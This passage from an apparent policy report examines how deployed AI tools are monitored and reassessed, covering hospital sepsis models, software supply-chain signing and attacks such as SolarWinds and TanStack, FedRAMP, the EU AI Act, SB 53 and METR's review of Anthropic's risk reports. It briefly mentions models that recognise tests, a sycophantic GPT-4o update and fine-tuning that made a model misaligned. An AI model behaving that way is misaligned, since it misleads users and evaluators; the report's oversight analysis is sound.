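According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and three years after Epic released a better model. The local check had worked, but other hospitals did not have to act on it.

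### How far local checks can go

The Michigan researchers found the problem by checking the model against thousands of patient records. No event report would have revealed it. Few hospitals have a research team that can repeat this for every tool. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis models without first validating them on their own patients. According to 24x7, the American Hospital Association has told the FDA that hospitals face infrastructure and resource barriers, and it wants oversight to focus on higher-risk devices.

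Some device makers argue that existing rules are enough. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* describes comments that point to companies' quality systems, which already cover feedback, complaints and faulty products. These systems can help a company correct a known fault, but someone has to notice a fault before they can complain about it. In the example of the 50 hospitals, a complaints department would receive few more complaints than usual.

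In the study of the second version of Epic's sepsis model, the definition of sepsis depended partly on whether a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could prompt those orders and then be counted as correct even if the patient didn't have sepsis. Wong and colleagues therefore compared sepsis rates before and after the new version was introduced and found no significant change, which makes a large distortion less likely.

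Their study also covers only the period just after launch. It shows how much performance differs between hospitals, but not how it changes over several years at one of them. To detect such drift, a hospital would have to repeat the comparison at intervals, using the same definition of sepsis each time.

### The FDA's contract with ECRI

On December 3, 2026, ECRI, a nonprofit that works on health care safety, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use (ECRI, 2026). Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that ECRI will form an advisory group of American hospitals and analyse 12 months of data on devices in use. ECRI plans to publish independent evaluations and public interactive dashboards.

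If hospitals contribute data on all the patients a device assessed, which MAUDE lacks, ECRI can calculate error rates. By combining data from many hospitals, it could also detect a decline in performance too small for any one of them to see. In the earlier example, a rise from 50 missed cancers to 75 would be much easier to spot in the combined data. But ECRI would still need to know which patients had cancer, and those diagnoses may arrive late.

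The choice of hospitals will affect the results. Those that volunteer may already have good data and staff who check their tools, so devices could perform better there than elsewhere. ECRI could reduce this problem by recruiting small and rural hospitals, although they may need money or technical help to take part.

ECRI has also opened its problem-reporting network to cases that involve AI. It investigates the reports and shares its findings with the people who submit them. Reporting is voluntary and depends on someone noticing an error, so the network misses errors that no one notices or reports, much as MAUDE does. It may still collect problems that fall below the FDA's threshold for a mandatory report.

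Neither programme decides what a hospital should do when a device gets worse. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, advises hospitals to decide, before buying a device, who has the authority to take it offline. He also doubts that a doctor's brief glance offers much protection unless the hospital checks how often doctors catch the device's mistakes. The hospital using the message assistant ran such a check in January, when it slipped faulty drafts into the nurses' queues.

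The monitoring project has no results yet. Hospital recruitment runs until March 2027, so if the 12 months of data collection begin only after that, they will end in spring 2028. Manufacturers may update many of the devices in the meantime. Unless the hospitals record which version produced each patient's result, an average for the year could combine results from a good version and a bad one.

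## Software supply chains: records of what is running and authorisation that can lapse

Software engineers already have tools for recording which version of a program is running and where it came from. The US government has also begun to require suppliers of online services to keep updating the evidence on which its approval depends. Both practices would have helped the hospital in September, when it had no record that anything had changed, but neither would have shown whether the assistant had started to miss emergencies.

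### From source code to a server

Suppose the hospital's own developers fix a fault in the connector, the program that sends patients' messages to the model. The new release goes through these steps:

1. A developer submits the change and a colleague approves it. The code-hosting service records both names and the exact state of the source code.
2. A build platform, which turns source code into an installable package, fetches that source code and builds the package.
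3. The platform calculates the package's cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that depends on everything in the file. A tiny change gives a completely different hash. Under the common SHA-256 method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.
4. The platform writes an attestation, a signed statement of which source code and build instructions produced the package with that hash. It signs with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature.
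5. The platform adds a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in the package and their versions.
6. Before installing the package, the hospital's server calculates the hash again, checks the signature, and confirms that the source and the build platform are the ones it expects. If any check fails, it refuses the package.

The hash shows whether someone altered the package after the build. The SBOM is more useful later, when someone finds a flaw in a component. After researchers found a serious flaw in the Log4j library in December 2021, many organisations spent weeks working out which of their programs contained it. With an SBOM for every program, they could have searched those lists for Log4j.

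The open-source framework in-toto connects the steps in a software supply chain. The project's owner signs a plan that sets out the steps and who may perform each one. Each step then produces a signed record of the hashes of its input and output files. If someone swaps a file between the review and the build, the hashes recorded for those two steps don't match.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a build process resists tampering. SLSA's *Build* page gives four levels.

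| Level | Requirement | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes |
| 2 | A signed record from a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build |

A package full of bugs can reach level 3, because the levels grade how developers built it and not what it does.

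### The same records for a model

If the hospital downloaded an open-weight model, it could treat it as another software package. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes and signs the list, so the signature check fails if any file is replaced. Since 2025, Nvidia has signed the models it publishes in its catalogue. The two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for models and datasets, so developers can use them to write an AI bill of materials.

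| Part of the system | Useful record | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hashes, signed by the developer | How the model behaves |
| Training data | Hash, source and licence of each dataset | Whether the data are accurate, and whether training really used them |
| System prompt | Hash of the text, signed by whoever approved it | How the text affects replies |
| Tools | Hashes and an SBOM for software the hospital runs | Changes to outside services that the tools call |

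The record for training data is much weaker than the record for source code. With ordinary software, a second team can often rebuild the package from the same source and check that the hashes match. Retraining a large model is very expensive, and small differences in the order in which chips add numbers usually change the weights. So the hospital would have to take the developer's word that the listed data produced the model.

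A list of datasets is also harder to use than a list of software libraries. The hospital can look up which versions of a library have a known flaw, but it has no comparable way to look up what a dataset does to a model. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless data could weaken a model's refusals.

Signing is more useful for compressed models. A compressed copy has a different hash, so the original developer's signature doesn't cover it. Whoever made the copy has to sign it again, and a customer who checks the signatures will notice the new one.

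Signing could also protect system prompts. If xAI's servers had rejected any prompt without a reviewer's signature, the unauthorised edit to Grok in May 2025 would have failed, unless the person who made it could also sign. The check would probably not have stopped the faulty update in July, because xAI released that one itself.

### Malicious software with valid signatures

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for managing computer networks. Attackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence broke into the company's build system and installed a program that swapped one source file for a malicious version when an Orion build started, then restored the original when the build finished. SolarWinds signed the result as usual, so checking the signature would not have revealed the tampering. About 18,000 customers received the malicious updates in 2020, and the attackers then broke into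 a much smaller number of them, including several federal agencies.

Rebuilding Orion on a clean machine from the stored source code could have exposed the swap. Testing the finished product might not have, because the malicious code stayed inactive for up to two weeks and checked for security tools before acting. Evaluators face a similar problem with a model that recognises tests.

Attackers got past newer protections on May 11, 2026. Many open-source projects build their packages on GitHub, where each build job can obtain a short-lived token that identifies it and lets it sign packages. According to SLSA (2026), the attackers exploited a misconfigured build process at TanStack, which makes tools for web developers. They planted files in a cache that later builds reuse, and read the signing token from the build machine's memory. They compromised 84 package files across 42 TanStack packages,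 and the attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

The attestations on the malicious TanStack packages were cryptographically valid. devtake, a technology news site, called this the first documented case of a malicious package on npm, the main JavaScript registry, with a valid SLSA level 3 record. The SLSA project disputes the level because TanStack's build platform did not meet the isolation requirements for level 3. The objection is fair, and it shows that customers can't rely on the signature alone. They also need someone to inspect the build platform and check whether it meets its claimed level.

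An outside researcher reported the attack about 20 minutes after the malicious versions appeared. TanStack had no alerts for unexpected releases and acknowledged that it had "learned about the compromise from a third party". A hospital that waited a day before installing new package versions would probably have avoided this attack, but it would also have to wait a day for security fixes.

### Permission that depends on current evidence

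A US federal agency needs an authorisation to operate before it can use a computer system. *Outpaced*, Carroll's (2026) study of this process in the military, explains that the authorisation covers the people, procedures and technology involved in a particular mission. Using the same software for a different mission requires a separate authorisation. Under this rule, the hospital would have needed a new approval for the children's clinic in November, even though the software hadn't changed.

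Requiring authorisation causes delays. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who said that fixes for known problems had been "sitting on the shelf" while they waited for authorisation.

FedRAMP (the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program) assesses cloud services centrally so that agencies can share the results, but each agency must still decide whether to accept the risk. FedRAMP (2025) describes its older process as in crisis by late 2024. Approval took more than a year, sometimes nearly two, and only just over 350 services had been approved in 13 years.

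Its replacement, FedRAMP 20x, uses Key Security Indicators, which FedRAMP describes as summaries of the security capabilities it expects of a cloud service. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025), a report by a participant in the first pilot, contrasts them with the long lists of controls and static documents that suppliers had to produce before.

Services fall into classes from A to D, with D the most demanding. For Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level, FedRAMP (2026) requires at least two automated methods of checking each indicator. When a supplier applies, it must have verified its evidence within the previous seven days, and an independent assessor must have finished an assessment within the previous three months.

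The hospital could check its record-access limit in a similar way. One program could read the server's settings every hour, and another could try to fetch a different patient's record and confirm that the server refuses. If someone turned off the limit, the hospital would know within an hour, whereas a yearly audit might not discover the change for months.

Approval can also lapse. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, the programme now uses "ongoing certification" because many people took "continuous monitoring" to mean only vulnerability scanning. A supplier that doesn't meet the ongoing requirements loses its certification. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) lists what suppliers must report every quarter, including major changes, accepted vulnerabilities, and a list of incidents or a statement that there were none. From January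 2027, an independent assessor must review every indicator each year, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026).

FedRAMP has begun to enforce a basic requirement that suppliers answer its emails. It introduced the rule after warnings about an emergency security directive failed to reach them. FedRAMP (2026) reported that 652 services responded to a test message in July 2026 and ten did not. FedRAMP tried other contacts and asked the suppliers' government customers for help. It then gave the ten until August 4 to submit a plan or lose their certification the next day. The test shows only that someone reads the messages, but a supplier can't act on a notice about a dangerous fault if nobody reads it.

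### Notices of change

Suppliers used to need permission to make a significant change to a service that the government used. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced that they could notify agencies instead. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out the rules, which become mandatory in stages from 2027.

| Type of change | Notice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | None | Tuning a service's performance settings |
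| Adaptive | Within 10 business days after the change | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing customers' data to new services |
| Transformative | 30 and 10 business days before the change, then again after it is finished and after it is verified | Adding an AI feature that trains on federal customers' data |
| Move to another certification class | New assessment required | Moving from Class B to Class C |

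Each notice must give the reason for the change, its effect on customers and a plan for testing it, in a form that both people and software can read. The hospital could use these notices in Srivastava's scheme for deciding which evidence to retest.

However, the categories are about security risk and fit the hospital's problems badly. If its provider followed these rules, the new model in March would probably count as adaptive. The provider could then wait two weeks before telling anyone, and by then an assistant that writes 1,000 drafts a week would have written 2,000 with the new model. The provider might reasonably classify September's cheaper serving software as routine performance tuning and send no notice.

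### How far 20x has got

FedRAMP granted the AI company Perplexity the first full Class C certification under 20x in late October 2026. In *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, Will (2026) also counted seven certifications in Class A, the new entry level, and about 26 from the pilots, including one for ChatGPT. Nearly 100 more products had begun the process, including some from Anthropic.

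The indicators measure the security of the service, so Perplexity could pass every check and still give wrong answers. However, Perplexity presented its certification as a step towards giving public servants accurate technology.

There is little evidence on results. FedRAMP has said that agencies already use the pilot services widely, but that it lacks the data to demonstrate this. In its review of the second pilot, which received 14 qualifying submissions, FedRAMP (2026) concluded that suppliers could build automated checks into their existing tools, but that assessors were unsure how deeply to test. The depth of testing matters because suppliers write their own checks, and a badly written check can pass every hour without testing anything useful. FedRAMP found that reviews went faster when assessors read the code behind the checks and when suppliers clearly defined what would count as a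 failure.

Publishing a standard format doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. NIST and FedRAMP began developing OSCAL, a machine-readable format for security documents, in 2016. In 2025, FedRAMP processed more than 100 authorisations under its older rules, and none of the submissions used OSCAL (FedRAMP, 2026). AI bills of materials could also go unused unless large customers insist on them.

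Officials also have to read the evidence. The DoD Office of Inspector General examined five military systems that relied on approved cloud services. The officials responsible for all five had not considered the risks described in the services' authorisation and monitoring documents, because they thought the central approval process was enough. A hospital committee could make the same mistake with its provider's reports.

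### Continuous authorisation in the Defense Department

The Defense Department grants some of the software it develops a continuous authorisation to operate, which lets a team release new versions without seeking approval for each one. The U.S. Army's *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024) requires an existing authorisation, certified development platforms and pipelines, a process for managing releases, and continuous monitoring of the live system. A pipeline is a series of automated steps that builds and tests each version and blocks any that falls below a set threshold.

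Under this approach, the hospital would approve the tests instead of each new set of instructions. An edit to the system prompt could go live the same day if the assistant still flagged all 60 planted emergencies and the graders found its drafts no worse. The approval would depend on the quality of those tests, and repeated use would gradually make them less reliable, as Feng and colleagues' simulations showed.

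A 2022 department memo calls continuous authorisation "a privilege" and the "gold standard", according to FedTech (2025). Public figures on how many systems have it are hard to find. Carroll searched public and internal government sources for baseline data on how long ordinary authorisations take and found none. Without a baseline, nobody can say how much time the reforms have saved, let alone whether they have prevented attacks.

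Carroll recommends that once a system meets the most important security requirements, officials should have AI systems attack it continuously instead of treating the remaining requirements as a checklist. This would test what the system does under attack, which a record of its origin can't show. Carroll acknowledges that officials might trust the results too much, and that a collection of known weaknesses would itself be a target.

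### What happens to a certificate after a patch

A Common Criteria certificate applies to one named version of a product in one configuration. When the supplier fixes a security flaw, the customer must either install the fix and leave the certified version, or keep the certified version with a known flaw. A certificate can be extended to cover minor updates, but according to *SoK*, the procedure is much slower than attackers are.

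The configuration can drift too. An administrator might allow an older form of encryption to support one old machine and never switch it off. Sometimes a required setting disappears when the device restarts. The certificate still looks the same, and nobody is responsible for checking the configuration.

Even when first issued, a certificate may cover less than buyers assume. Suppliers choose which parts of the product to include, so an evaluation can leave out the features that customers use most. *SoK* cites a certified card-payment terminal that researchers defeated by making a hole in the casing and pushing a paperclip through it to tap the wiring inside.

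*SoK* sorts such failures into nine classes. Seven come from avoidable decisions by the supplier, such as claiming features the product lacks. The other two, drift after certification and the limited search for vulnerabilities, come from how the scheme works. The review draws partly on its author's experience at one American laboratory from 2019 to 2021, and it doesn't estimate how common each failure is.

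It does suggest a practical remedy for drift, a command that reports whether a device is still in its certified configuration. Some suppliers already provide tools that do this. The customer could use the command to see when the certificate had stopped applying, though it wouldn't extend the certificate to a new version.

### Product, process or stable core

An evaluator who wants a certificate to stay valid through frequent updates can change what it covers. Each choice of coverage would give the hospital a different assurance.

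| What the evaluator certifies | What the hospital could rely on | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| One version of the product | The January version passed the January tests | The provider replaces the model in March |
| The process that produces versions | Every version passed an agreed set of tests before release | An attacker gets into the process, or a fault falls outside the tests |
| A stable core | The server still blocks access to other patients' records | The harm comes from a part outside the core |

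The hospital already has a stable core in its record-access limit, which doesn't depend on the model. It should put as many other safety rules as possible into software that rarely changes. For example, a simple program could send any message containing "chest pain" to a nurse without waiting for the model.

But a fixed list of phrases won't cover every emergency, and the hospital bought a language model partly because patients describe their symptoms in many different ways. *SoK* points out that Common Criteria tests work through lists, such as the encryption methods a device supports, but nobody can write a complete list of what a model should do.

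Certifying the process suits this changing part better, provided the process includes tests of behaviour. A SLSA level would show only that the provider built the model's software securely, so the provider could have met level 3 and still released a version that missed one emergency in ten. The sensible arrangement for the hospital is to certify the core once, retest it when it changes, and approve a process for everything else.

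### What a hosted model's customer can't check

The hospital can verify the signature on its connector and keep a hash of its own system prompt, but it can't hash a model it never receives. The provider could send a signed statement that it is running a particular set of weights, but the hospital couldn't tell whether those weights had produced a given reply.

The hospital also can't see which server handled a request, whether the provider compressed the model or added instructions, or what the provider's classifiers screened out. A signed statement could be honest but wrong about some requests. In August 2025, a bug sent up to 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server, and Anthropic took weeks to find out. Statistical tracking can reveal some such changes, but not their causes.

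Special hardware could close part of the gap. Some chips can measure the software a server loads and sign the result with a key that the server's operator can't extract. Apple uses this approach for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some of its AI requests. Apple publishes the software for outsiders to inspect, and an iPhone sends its request only to a server whose signed measurement matches a published version.

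A provider that wants to keep its model secret could publish only the hashes of its weights, safeguards and serving software, and have the hardware confirm them with each reply. The hospital wouldn't learn what these components contained, but in September it would have seen the serving software's hash change and could have rerun the 60 planted emergencies that day.

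## Rules on when an AI model must be assessed again

A signed record of changes would have let the hospital rerun its tests in September, but would not have required anyone to do so. Laws and company policies set out when someone has to assess a model again. The main ones are the European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and large developers' own policies, such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). They use five kinds of trigger.

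| Trigger | Rule in December 2026 | Evidence required | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Code of Practice: at least every six months for a developer's most capable models | Updated report on the model's risks | The EU's AI Office |
| Date | Anthropic: every three to six months | Report on the risks of its released models and some internal ones | Two Anthropic executives, and outside reviewers in some cases |
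| Modification | AI Act: substantial modification of a high-risk system (not yet applicable) | New conformity assessment | The provider or an outside body, depending on the system |
| Modification | SB 53: new or substantially modified frontier model | Public report, no later than the model's release | Nobody in advance; the state attorney general can sue |
| Training compute | AI Act: more than 10^25 operations | Notice to the European Commission, then evaluations and a risk assessment | The EU's AI Office |
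| Capability gain | Anthropic: a released model significantly more capable than any it has analysed | Analysis of that model's risks | Anthropic |
| Incident | SB 53: within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Description of the incident | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Incident | RAISE Act, from January 2027: within 72 hours | Description of the incident | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |

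### Substantial modification in the EU

The AI Act sets its strictest rules for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and software that screens job applicants. Before release, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Article 43(4) requires another assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

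Suppose the hospital were in Europe and its message assistant were a high-risk system, approved for adult patients. The move to the children's clinic in November would probably require a new assessment, because it changes the assistant's intended purpose. The new model in March is harder to classify. It affects compliance if it makes the assistant too inaccurate, but someone has to test the assistant to find out. A careless provider could skip the tests and conclude that no new assessment was due because it had seen no loss of accuracy.

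Changes that the provider planned in advance do not require a new assessment, much like changes under an FDA change plan. Article 43(4) states this explicitly for systems that continue to learn after release. The provider must define the changes at the time of the first assessment and describe them in the technical documentation, along with the measures that will keep the system compliant. A system with a precise plan could retrain every night without a new assessment until its certificate expired, but a note that the provider "may update the model" would not be enough. Certificates from outside assessors last at most five years for regulated products and four for other high-risk systems.

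Article 72 is meant to cover what the plan leaves out. The provider has to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life and use them to check that the system still complies. The article doesn't set a sample size, though how long a check takes depends heavily on how quickly data come in. The sequential test that took the hospital about 15 weeks with 50 labelled drafts a week would take about 15 years for a provider that labels only 50 a year.

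None of these high-risk rules is binding yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments published in July delayed the high-risk obligations for many systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, says the provisions that took effect on December 2, 2026 concern new prohibitions and the transparency of AI-generated content.

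A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply will generally be exempt unless its design changes significantly. This gives a company a reason to leave an old system unchanged, even if an update would make it safer.

### When a customer becomes the provider

A hospital that builds its own assistant on another developer's model may legally be the assistant's provider. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, explain that under Article 25 a company takes on a high-risk provider's obligations if it gives a general-purpose model a medical purpose, sells the result under its own name or substantially modifies it. The model's developer must then give the new provider the information it needs.

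Khan and Saeed warn that a developer outside the EU might not supply the documentation, and that the customer's contract might give it no way to insist. They recommend making the documentation a condition of purchase. The hospital could ask for advance notice of model changes in the same contract.

Fine-tuning can also change who is responsible for the general-purpose model itself. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified version if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Meta trained Llama-3.3-70B, which has 70 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens. A common approximation of training compute is 6 × weights × tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations for the original model and a threshold of 2.1 × 10^24. A customer who fine-tuned the model on ten million tokens would use 4.2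 × 10^18 operations, about 500,000 times less than the threshold.

This model became misaligned after researchers fine-tuned it on risky financial data. The one-third rule is a poor guide to whether a model should be tested again. It does spare small companies a lot of paperwork, and it would be unreasonable to treat every customer with a small dataset as the developer of a large model.

### The Code of Practice and the Commission's powers

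The Code of Practice is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has this risk. The developer gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a model report explaining why the developer considers the risks acceptable.

The developer has to update this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. Possible grounds include further training, new tools, more computing power when the model runs, a change in how people use the model, or a serious incident. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it has to finish the update before releasing the changed model in the EU.

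This trigger is broader than the others in the table, and the experiments support making it so. UK AISI's cyber tests, for example, showed that a larger token budget can make a model far more capable without further training. The trigger's weakness is that the developer decides whether its own explanation still holds. The six-month update limits how long a wrong decision can last, although a developer can skip the update if the model hasn't changed or if a more capable one is due within a month.

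Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, noted before then that the delay for high-risk systems would not change this date. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order the provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With these powers, the Commission can reassess a model without waiting for the developer to decide that a trigger has been met.

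### California and New York

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators.

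The statute does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in a published safety framework how they decide whether a change qualifies, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. A developer therefore writes much of the test it has to meet. Publication lets outsiders compare the test with what the developer later does, but a sufficiently vague test would be very hard to violate.

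The duty to report incidents under SB 53 would rarely help a hospital, because the law is mainly about catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. If an assistant missed three heart attacks, the developer would probably not have to report it. Reporting an incident also doesn't oblige the developer to repeat its assessment, whereas a serious incident under the EU Code can require an updated model report.

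New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to bring it closer to California's SB 53, and the amendments followed in 2026. The final law uses SB 53's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its main additions are the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the new oversight office. Neither state requires a model to pass an assessment before its developer releases it.

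### What the developers have promised

Companies used to define their triggers more precisely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called for a full assessment when a model reached four times the "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) of the last one assessed, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. The first version of OpenAI's policy had a similar trigger at a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's had one at a sixfold increase. All three companies have since replaced these numbers with judgements about capability.

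Under Anthropic's current policy, the company analyses a released model separately if it is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. Once the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The policy doesn't put a number on "significantly". The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, not when staff begin using the model, so a slow determination also delays the deadline.

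The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models and significant changes in how the company deploys an existing one, such as releasing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it. A change is covered if it means the earlier report no longer reasonably applies. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a further assessment if a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

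All three policies address catastrophic harm, which limits their use to an ordinary customer. OpenAI published its framework ten days before the GPT-4o update that flattered users, but the framework did not track flattery as a risk. Anthropic's misrouted requests in 2025 made Claude worse, so a trigger based on capability gains would not have caught them either.

The companies also choose the consequences. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that Anthropic calls its public safety goals "no hard commitments". Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do alone from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. It declines to adopt the stricter measures unilaterally because less careful competitors might then set the pace of AI development. This argument is serious, but under this policy, crossing a threshold may lead to more reports and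 research without restricting a model.

### A test of outside review

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate and automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold.

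In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version expressed less certainty, with a central estimate just below 2 and a higher figure described as plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private report and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

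In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR thought the public report understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. METR therefore faulted the reporting, because "less than 2" was consistent with the estimate but concealed how close the estimate was to 2.

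Nobody could have found this from the public report, and METR's lighter reviews would not have been enough either. In the evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026), evaluators had ten business days of API access and did not set out to check compliance with Anthropic's thresholds. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. The review of the research section drew on a much deeper investigation, with internal data and interviews from August 12 to October 29.

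Even that investigation left readers unable to check the main conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The concern may well be justified, but readers have to trust METR on much of the evidence, as they previously had to trust Anthropic.

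Review was also slow. METR published its review on November 5, 113 days after the July 15 date that the risk report covered. At double the old pace, a company would make as much progress in those 113 days as it used to make in seven and a half months. METR had already objected in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February report overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate the research before fully automating it.

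The estimates were too uncertain to show whether the threshold had been met. METR's main analysis found that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined capability index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. If Anthropic had to show that the acceleration was below 2, as in a non-inferiority test, the upper limit of 2.8 would mean that it had failed to do so, and the safeguards would start. Under its actual policy, the safeguards start only when the company determines that the threshold has been met, so it could wait.

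Estimates of acceleration also depend on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including recent internal models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. A regulator that looked only at released models would have seen less acceleration and seen it later.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's assessment as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing personally and had not seen the redacted evidence. On November 10, four days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models. Outsiders can't tell whether METR's review influenced that decision. Zinner points out that Anthropic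 withheld the forecasts behind the decision.

The "observe or expect" wording worked well here, because benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them. The rule on outside review is weaker. Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has itself concluded crosses the research threshold. A company that underestimates its acceleration can therefore also avoid the mandatory check on that estimate. METR carried out its review anyway, and since April 2026 Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request an external review.

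It is unclear how the rule applies now. The policy's plan for this threshold includes outside review of risk reports, but the section on review ties that requirement to a particular model that has crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic does not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have crossed it. Anthropic could remove the doubt by commissioning an outside review of its next report. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

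### Training compute as a trigger

A developer can calculate training compute before training starts. If it plans to run 20,000 chips for 90 days, and each performs 10^15 operations a second at 40% efficiency, the total is about 6.2 × 10^25 operations. The developer would know months in advance that its model would exceed the EU threshold of 10^25 but not the American one of 10^26. No other trigger in the table gives this much warning. An outsider could also check the figure, to some extent, against chip purchases and cloud bills, and a model that behaves differently when tested can't lower it.

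In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argued for using compute as an initial filter for models that deserve closer examination, rather than as a measure of how dangerous they are. A fixed compute threshold also spares small developers from having to prove that their models are harmless. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker replied that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

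Anthropic's recent models support Hooker's objection. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) says an Anthropic executive confirmed that this figure includes training after the initial stage. A reply to the post points out that the largest models may still have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

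If Anthropic counts compute the way SB 53 does, most of its 2026 models are not frontier models under the law, so it did not have to publish reports on them or on modified versions of them. Anthropic publishes detailed reports on its major models anyway, so this gap in the law may have made little difference so far. But a less open competitor could release an equally capable model and lawfully publish nothing about its catastrophic risks.

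The EU's lower threshold probably still covers many of these models, but it will face the same problem later. Anthropic's policy gives a threefold improvement in algorithms as its example of a normal year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today could be reproduced with 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, which is below the EU threshold. backslashN worries that such improvements would also undermine international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters would eventually be enough to train these models.

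A lower threshold would catch more models, but it would also catch many harmless ones, and it would have to keep falling. It would still miss changes made after training, because new tools and larger token budgets add no training compute, and the fine-tuning that makes a model less safe often adds almost none. For the hospital, a compute threshold might have flagged the new model in March, but not the later changes.

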